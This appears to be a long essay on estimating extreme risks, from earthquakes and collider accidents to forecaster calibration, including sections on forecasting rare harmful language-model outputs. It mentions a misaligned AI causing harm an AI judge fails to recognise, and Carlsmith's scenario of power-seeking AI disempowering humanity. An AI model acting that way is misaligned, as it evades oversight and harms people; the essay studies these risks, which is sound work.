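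Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Their energy therefore follows a power law with an exponent of about two-thirds, so the mean energy would be infinite without an upper limit. Setting that limit at magnitude 8 off northeastern Japan removed the part of the tail that mattered most and gave a magnitude 9 earthquake a probability of zero. A few centuries of detailed records contained no magnitude 9 earthquake there, but geologists had already found sand that a tsunami left far inland in 869.

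The physics of plate motion provided a better cap on magnitude. The plates move past each other at a known rate, and earthquakes have to release much of the resulting strain. The seismologists Yan Kagan and David Jackson used this reasoning to argue that the largest subduction zones can all produce earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more. They estimated that magnitude-9 earthquakes occur in the Tohoku area about once every 400 years on average. They published their analysis after the disaster, but the method does not require a previous magnitude-9 earthquake in the area.

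### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can make the value of protection against climate change infinite. His dismal theorem concerns how much consumption people should give up today to secure one more unit in an uncertain future.

Suppose climate damage D reduces future consumption to e<sup>−D</sup> times its normal level. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard economic model, its value is proportional to e<sup>ηD</sup>, where η measures their aversion to risk. If D follows a normal distribution with a known spread, very large damage is improbable enough that the average value of the extra unit is finite.

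But people have to estimate the spread from limited observations. Averaging over the spreads that the data allow, with a standard prior, turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law. With fifty observations, the exponent is 49, and the tail is far thinner than any in the pandemic data. Even so, e<sup>ηD</sup> eventually grows faster than any power of D, so its average is infinite for any finite number of observations.

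William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions, where the tail is very fat, the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society cannot learn and act in time. He also objected that the assumption about consumption would commit society to paying almost anything to remove an infinitesimal chance of ruin.

Nordhaus's objection to the infinity is sound. At D = 25, a world economy of $100 trillion a year would shrink to about $1,400, and the infinity comes from even larger values of D, at which no economy could exist. Weitzman recognised that a limit on the loss makes the answer finite, but he argued that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. Nordhaus's reply does not refute this weaker claim. The same problem arose with the population cap, but it is harder here because nobody can count how bad the end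 of civilisation would be. A limit on badness is also the kind of assumption that Beckstead and Thomas find hard to accept.

### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of AI language models must make a similar extrapolation. They may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. A model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Even if none of the thousand test answers is harmful, developers can measure how likely the worst queries are to produce one.

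In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume the scores have a tail of the ξ = 0 type. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend the line. On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. For example, if the worst query in 100 has probability 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has probability 10<sup>−4</sup>, the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> for the worst in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup> for the worst in 100,000.

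The tests used Anthropic models from 2024 and queries requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal fit to all the scores. Its forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method did better with larger samples, and its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude 86% of the time.

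Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit 72%. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

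The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to deployments of that size, and they may be right, but checking a forecast for the worst query in a billion would require roughly a billion queries.

When harmful answers are rare, it takes many samples to estimate how often a model gives them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original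 gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth.

A single answer to each request is poor evidence that a model is safe. The most likely answer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Across five small models, importance sampling broadly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

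The comparison is imprecise for very rare answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of one in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For one model and request, importance sampling gave an estimate of five in a trillion, which is too small to check with ordinary sampling on this scale. For a paraphrase of the same request, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high.

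Since the wording matters so much, a developer needs estimates for many queries. Angell and colleagues wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and used a random 30% of the results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the first and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both.

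### Mechanisms absent from the data

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may change their queries in response to a model's answers, and that users may find new uses for models. Angell and colleagues use another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and they warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge does not recognise. The judge would count those answers as safe, and more sampling would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

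The pandemic records have a similar gap. Cirillo and Taleb and Marani and colleagues fitted the tails of their distributions to epidemics of diseases that no one had designed to kill as many people as possible. The distributions describe how deadly epidemics like these become, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that someone will build and release a worse pathogen, because nothing in the data depends on that probability.

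An analyst has to estimate such a mechanism separately and add it to the fitted risk. Suppose she accepts that a natural epidemic kills half of humanity once every 24,000 years on average, a risk of about 0.004% a year. She also has 10% credence that engineered pathogens add a further 0.1% a year, and 90% credence that they add nothing. Their expected contribution is 0.01% a year, more than twice the natural risk. She has to base that estimate on what she knows about laboratories, weapons programmes and the people who might use them, because a longer list of medieval plagues would improve only her estimate of the natural risk.

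## Errors in the argument behind an extreme estimate

Marani and colleagues had to correct a mistake in their epidemic estimate, and the correction moved it far outside its original interval. Such mistakes matter much more when an estimate is extreme, because the chance that the argument contains one may be far larger than the probability it gives.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysts' argument is sound. The analysts can only supply P(X given A), but what their readers need is

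P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. She also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand too. Her probability is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>,

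or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, she should be 99.9% sure that the argument had been flawed. The same doubts would barely affect a moderate estimate, turning a reported 10% into 9.99%.

The formula works the same way near one. Suppose a forecaster derives a 99.99% probability of catastrophe, gives the derivation a 5% chance of failing, and puts the risk at 10% if it does fail. Then

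P(X) = 0.9999 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 95.5%.

The chance of avoiding the catastrophe has gone from one in 10,000 to about one in 22. A derivation with a more extreme conclusion would not help, because replacing 99.99% with 100% still gives 95.5%. To justify a higher estimate, the forecaster has to make the derivation more reliable or show that the risk would be high even if the derivation were flawed.

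### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. Someone who estimates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation. The theory and model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. If T and M mean that the theory and model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

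P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in the calculation are independent of the rest. With 99% confidence in each part, the argument as a whole gets only 97%.

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Studies suggest that hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest one error per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and transcription errors. Software errors can also go unnoticed for years. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries took nine years to find because it appeared only with very large lists.

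Retractions are a rough guide to how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. On the other hand, biomedicine may be more error-prone than physics, and over a third of retractions involve misconduct.

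Many errors also do not affect the conclusion. Kent misstated one of the accelerator bounds by a factor of two in his critique of them. He corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried the figure, but his argument did not depend on it. Anyone who counts slips like this towards P(not A) should use a low value for P(X given not A), since most of them are harmless.

Errors in a theory can be much larger. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which generates additional heat, so he could not have allowed for it in his margin of error.

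Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. The designers were expert physicists who knew that a mistake could be deadly. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics involved but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

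The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 on the Space Shuttle programme's 25th flight. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. By the time the programme closed in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended with the loss of the shuttle and everyone aboard. The probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

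Before the first launch, someone who had heard both figures could have seen that the managers' figure was too low to use, even without siding with the engineers. With 99% confidence in the managers' figure and 1% in the engineers', she would have put the risk at about one in 9,000 per flight, eleven times the managers' figure. After one loss in 25 flights, her confidence in the engineers' figure would have risen to 89%.

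### Could the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. The best-known document on the question is a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller. IF PAN, a Polish physics institute, dates it to 1946, although popular accounts sometimes place it before the test. It may record earlier work, but the report itself cannot have persuaded anyone to go ahead with the test.

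Konopinski and his co-authors compared the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away, and found that the losses were larger. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any then planned could produce those. Kent considers the analysis convincing. He also notes that the three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the experimental basis was unsatisfactory. In the formula's terms, they argued that P(X given A) was practically zero and described one way in which A might be false, but they didn't put a number on either probability.

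Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck, fourteen years after the test. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton had set it as the limit above which the project should not proceed. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent infers that Compton probably said something like this, since he apparently never corrected Buck. The interview is evidence of what Compton said in 1959, but it does not show that anyone calculated such a probability in 1945.

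Other accounts describe less worry. Hans Bethe told Horgan he had never thought the test would set the atmosphere on fire, although he too was speaking long after the test had ended safely. Enrico Fermi took bets at Los Alamos on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* calls this a joke and reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible. Compton's number is therefore a poor precedent for a calculated risk of catastrophe, although it has inspired a proposal that AI companies calculate a comparable figure.

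Castle Bravo, eight years after the report on ignition, showed that bomb physicists could overlook an important nuclear reaction, though it did not show that the report was wrong.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The accelerator discussed by both Kent and Dar and colleagues is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in *Scientific American* that such a machine might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he called a disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety spread through the media.

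Wilczek then reviewed the danger with Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, the collisions would have to produce strangelets, and the strangelets would have to be negatively charged. A negative strangelet could attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. A positive one would gather electrons and stay harmlessly in the material where it landed. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

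They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. By their estimate, about 10<sup>28</sup> energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

Dar and colleagues found a possible gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before coming to rest. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in interstellar gas, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers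 would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about 10<sup>−19</sup> per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, this gives the bound of two in a billion a year.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this derivation. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. They say this would "easily overshadow" the bound, but that also depends on P(X given not A), which must be above about one in 1.5 million for the second term in the formula to exceed two in a billion.

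The derivation assumes that dangerous strangelets produced in space last long enough to reach a star, an assumption known to be open to challenge. If they decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, they would not reach one, but a strangelet produced in the laboratory might still last long enough to do harm. Jaffe and colleagues accept that the bound would then disappear. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) examines ways around the bounds and notes that these do not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets. Losing the bound would remove one reason for thinking the risk small, but it would not make a disaster likely. Readers would have to rely on the case against the four conditions.

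Kent also criticised how the reviewers interpreted their own numbers. In their first version, the Moon's survival implied bounds on the risk of destroying the Earth that were as weak as one in 10,000, and they described this as "a comfortable margin of error". He later guessed that they were reasoning from the case in which the collider was almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Cosmic rays should then have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be e<sup>−10,000</sup>. But if the risk at the collider were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be only one, and its chance of survival would be e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

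After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions. Their revised bounds for ten years of operation ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. They stressed that their case rested on physical theory. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version.

His own standard was much stricter. British nuclear waste policy accepted at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Scaled to the world population, that gives a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed can't show by itself that a risk is below this limit. Separate evidence would have to show that the risk is below one in a trillion even if the argument is flawed.

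### Black holes and independent arguments

The main concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might produce microscopic black holes. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, which most physicists consider unlikely. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that it could, and made a safety case with several layers of argument.

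They start from the premise that such black holes should evaporate in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking's original derivation relied on some assumptions that now look invalid, but physicists have reached the same result by other routes. The result also follows from the general principle of quantum mechanics that a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it.

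If black holes did not evaporate, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles. Cosmic rays would also have been producing these black holes, and the charge would slow them down as they passed through matter. The Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have lasted for billions of years, so stable charged black holes are either harmless or don't exist.

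The remaining danger is from stable, neutral black holes, which could pass straight through the Earth and the Sun. How fast one would grow depends on the distance at which gravity switches from its stronger form to the familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would not become dangerous within the solar system's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remnants of dead stars) that astronomers observe to have survived for at least a billion years. These ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. The survival of neutron stars, which are even denser, provides a further check.

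Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the probability at less than 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. That figure can only be a value for P(X given A), because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Multiple arguments for the same conclusion, like redundant software, help most when they fail independently. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if all three would fail if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is about one in 10,000. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

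This limit applies to the strangelet case. Kent thought the theoretical arguments and the astronomical bounds might be sufficient together even if neither was alone, but he warned that they are not independent. The bounds rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and behave, so an error in the theory might undermine both.

With black holes, a shared assumption partly works in favour of safety, because the failure of the first layer makes the second more likely to hold. A stable black hole is dangerous only if it can lose its charge, which it would do through a process that follows from quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles were wrong enough to stop evaporation, they would probably be wrong about the loss of charge as well. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would show that they were harmless.

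All the layers still share some sources of error, such as having the same two physicists do the analysis. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely. Safety cases also need new work when the machine changes. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and included astronomical sources of black holes that earlier work had left out.

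### Objections to the method

P(X given not A), the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest number to defend. The table shows how much the overall risk depends on it when the reported risk is one in a billion and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing.

| Risk if the argument fails | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
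| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

These results are too far apart for the formula to count as a measurement, but leaving out the second term doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who accepts the reported one in a billion is assuming that the risk would be well below one in a million even if the argument were wrong, and needs a reason for that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that when a choice can't be put off, rough expert judgments are all there is to work with.

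Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X given not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume the risk is that low without a substantial argument. The layers of the safety case arguably provide that argument, because most mistakes in the white-dwarf calculation would leave the case for evaporation intact. For the risk to exceed 0.15%, flaws would usually have to damage several layers at once.

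Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the expected losses cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but people can invent a mechanism for almost anything. Strangelets were different because physicists could break the mechanism down into conditions and test each one against theory and observation.

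The cancelling may also apply in part to colliders. Kent accepts that collider research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with 10<sup>−15</sup>. Such a benefit might justify the risk, but he insists that it would not make the risk negligible.

The method also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake in their own argument. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value. In their opening example, the overall probability is then

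0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>,

which is still about a hundred times the reported figure.

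## How people arrive at forecasts near zero or one

Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is flawed takes judgement, because nobody has counted how often safety cases for colliders turn out to be wrong. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe depend entirely on judgement. People often handle extreme probabilities badly when psychologists test them on questions with known answers.

### Wrong at a million to one

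In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. After each answer, people stated the probability that they were right. When they said they were 100% certain, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

In another experiment, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they had chosen correctly. Odds have no upper limit, so nobody had to round up to certainty. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1% of the time, but they were wrong 27% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were wrong 10% to 15% of the time, which justifies odds of only between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

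In a replication, people still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 was right, even after a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability. People seem to have believed the odds they gave. In a final study, 13 of 19 agreed to bet money on answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, although 12% of such answers were wrong.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists later objected that quiz questions tend to be misleading. When they drew questions at random from a subject, most of the overconfidence disappeared. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters also show little or no overconfidence, probably because they learn the outcome soon after each judgement, which forecasters of human extinction never do.

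These experiments apply to confidence that people get from their own memory and reasoning, which is the source of most forecasts of AI catastrophe, both high and low. They don't show that every claim of 10,000 to 1 should be cut to 9 to 1. Someone who runs a lottery, for example, can justify odds of 10,000 to 1 by counting the tickets.

### Four months of argument

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that research on superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, was meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, not to assess tail risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses how to adapt tournaments to questions about extinction, including the trade-off between rigour and relevance.

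The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The organisers could not score the long-run forecasts in time to pay for accuracy, so they paid participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The overall medians in the first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The other rows come from the tournament's questions on single causes.

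| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, so it would not count. Some participants may have had such a disaster in mind, which would make their extinction forecasts too high.

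Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that on the questions that divided people most, such as extinction caused by AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start, although the organisers had expected debate to bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Making extreme forecasts only for the long run is weak evidence of bias, since people would also do this if AI really became dangerous late and suddenly, but the overestimates are plainly errors about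 other people's views.

The format probably contributed too. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Participants complained of slow comment threads and of having to spread their effort over 59 questions. The two groups also agreed on many of the short-run questions, so the answers couldn't show which group was right about 2100.

A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about a twentieth.

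One result from the tournament favours the lower forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put total extinction risk at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own forecast was typical would have predicted other people's well without understanding their arguments.

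Recruitment also affected the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 6% forecast therefore may not represent the views of others in their fields.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, as Williams notes in a summary written with the institute. Their median forecast was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

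In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their forecasts by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median forecast was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

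The first median estimate for extinction is 750,000 times the second. In base-10 log-odds, the median fell by almost six units, about the same as going from even odds to one in a million. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Neither median is a good measure of what people believe. One in 15 million by 2100 is less than one in a billion a year. That is below the bound Dar and colleagues derived for a single accelerator, even though it also has to cover nuclear war and disease. Asking for a percentage, on the other hand, encourages whole-number answers, and even 1% is a high probability for the end of humanity. Many respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked.

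The comparison between hazards was much more stable. The median for AI was two-fifths of the total when people answered in percentages and half of it when they answered in odds. Polls may be useful for ranking dangers, or for tracking changes over time if the wording stays the same, even when the probabilities mean little.

Earlier polls had similar problems. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes 2017 surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, while the mean ranged from 11% to 18%. The means were high because more than a tenth of respondents gave 50% or more. In a 2015 poll, the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance" according to the same paper, so anyone who believed the risk was one in a million had to overstate it by a factor of ten thousand.

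An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that asking for odds would affect experts and superforecasters less than the public. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds moved the experts' forecast for AI half as far in log-odds as it moved the public's, the experts' forecast would fall from 3% to about one in 26,000.

Morris says people usually mistakenly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. In 2023 the institute planned to test whether forecasters contradict themselves about such probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It was also trying out comparisons, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

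*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a risk of 1 in 700 is larger than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. For risks below 1%, it suggests that expected frequencies may work better than percentages, and it advises against comparing frequencies with different denominators. For example, "two in a million" and "50 in a million" are easier to compare than "1 in 500,000" and "1 in 20,000".

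### Many steps and many safeguards

People who break a forecast into parts can also arrive at an extreme probability without holding an extreme view about any part. Suppose a disaster requires ten events, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. If the events are independent, the probability of the disaster is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. With twenty events, it is about 0.004%.

The steps may share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments are competent. If they are, each step has a 30% chance of going wrong, and if they aren't, it has a 90% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the probability of disaster is now

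½ × 0.3<sup>10</sup> + ½ × 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 17%,

almost thirty times the first answer. The calculation also covers only one route. With independent steps, a separate route with a 2% chance would raise the total from 0.6% to 2.6%.

Lists of safeguards push forecasts the other way, toward one. Suppose safety requires thirty safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 4%, so the probability of disaster is 96%. Suppose instead that one organisation runs them all, with an even chance of running them well, which makes each 99% reliable, or badly, which makes each 81% reliable. The chance that all hold then rises to 37%. Here too the forecaster may have left something out, such as people's ability to contain failures before they become disasters. If people can contain half of them, the original 96% falls to 48%.

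Yudkowsky calls the error behind many low forecasts the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters forget to raise their estimates for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones were passed. Surviving four stages would have disproved much of the theory that Trump would fail, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near one and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

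Yudkowsky's objection to the reasoning is sound, although one surprising result doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong. But the objection doesn't justify ignoring necessary steps. If a disaster truly requires a step with a 65% chance, its probability can't be above 65%, however strong the other arguments are.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known forecast of this kind about AI. He estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

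| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe but attractive version | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
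| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, so the method allows for correlation between steps, provided he really did imagine the earlier ones happening. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% more than doubles the product, to 12%. The steps also leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as a war in which people use AI weapons. Reviewers who filled in the same steps reached totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the breakdown helps show where people disagree but does little to resolve the disagreement.

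### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. Their four survival stories are that technical barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, that society bans the research, that powerful AI has goals compatible with human survival, or that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

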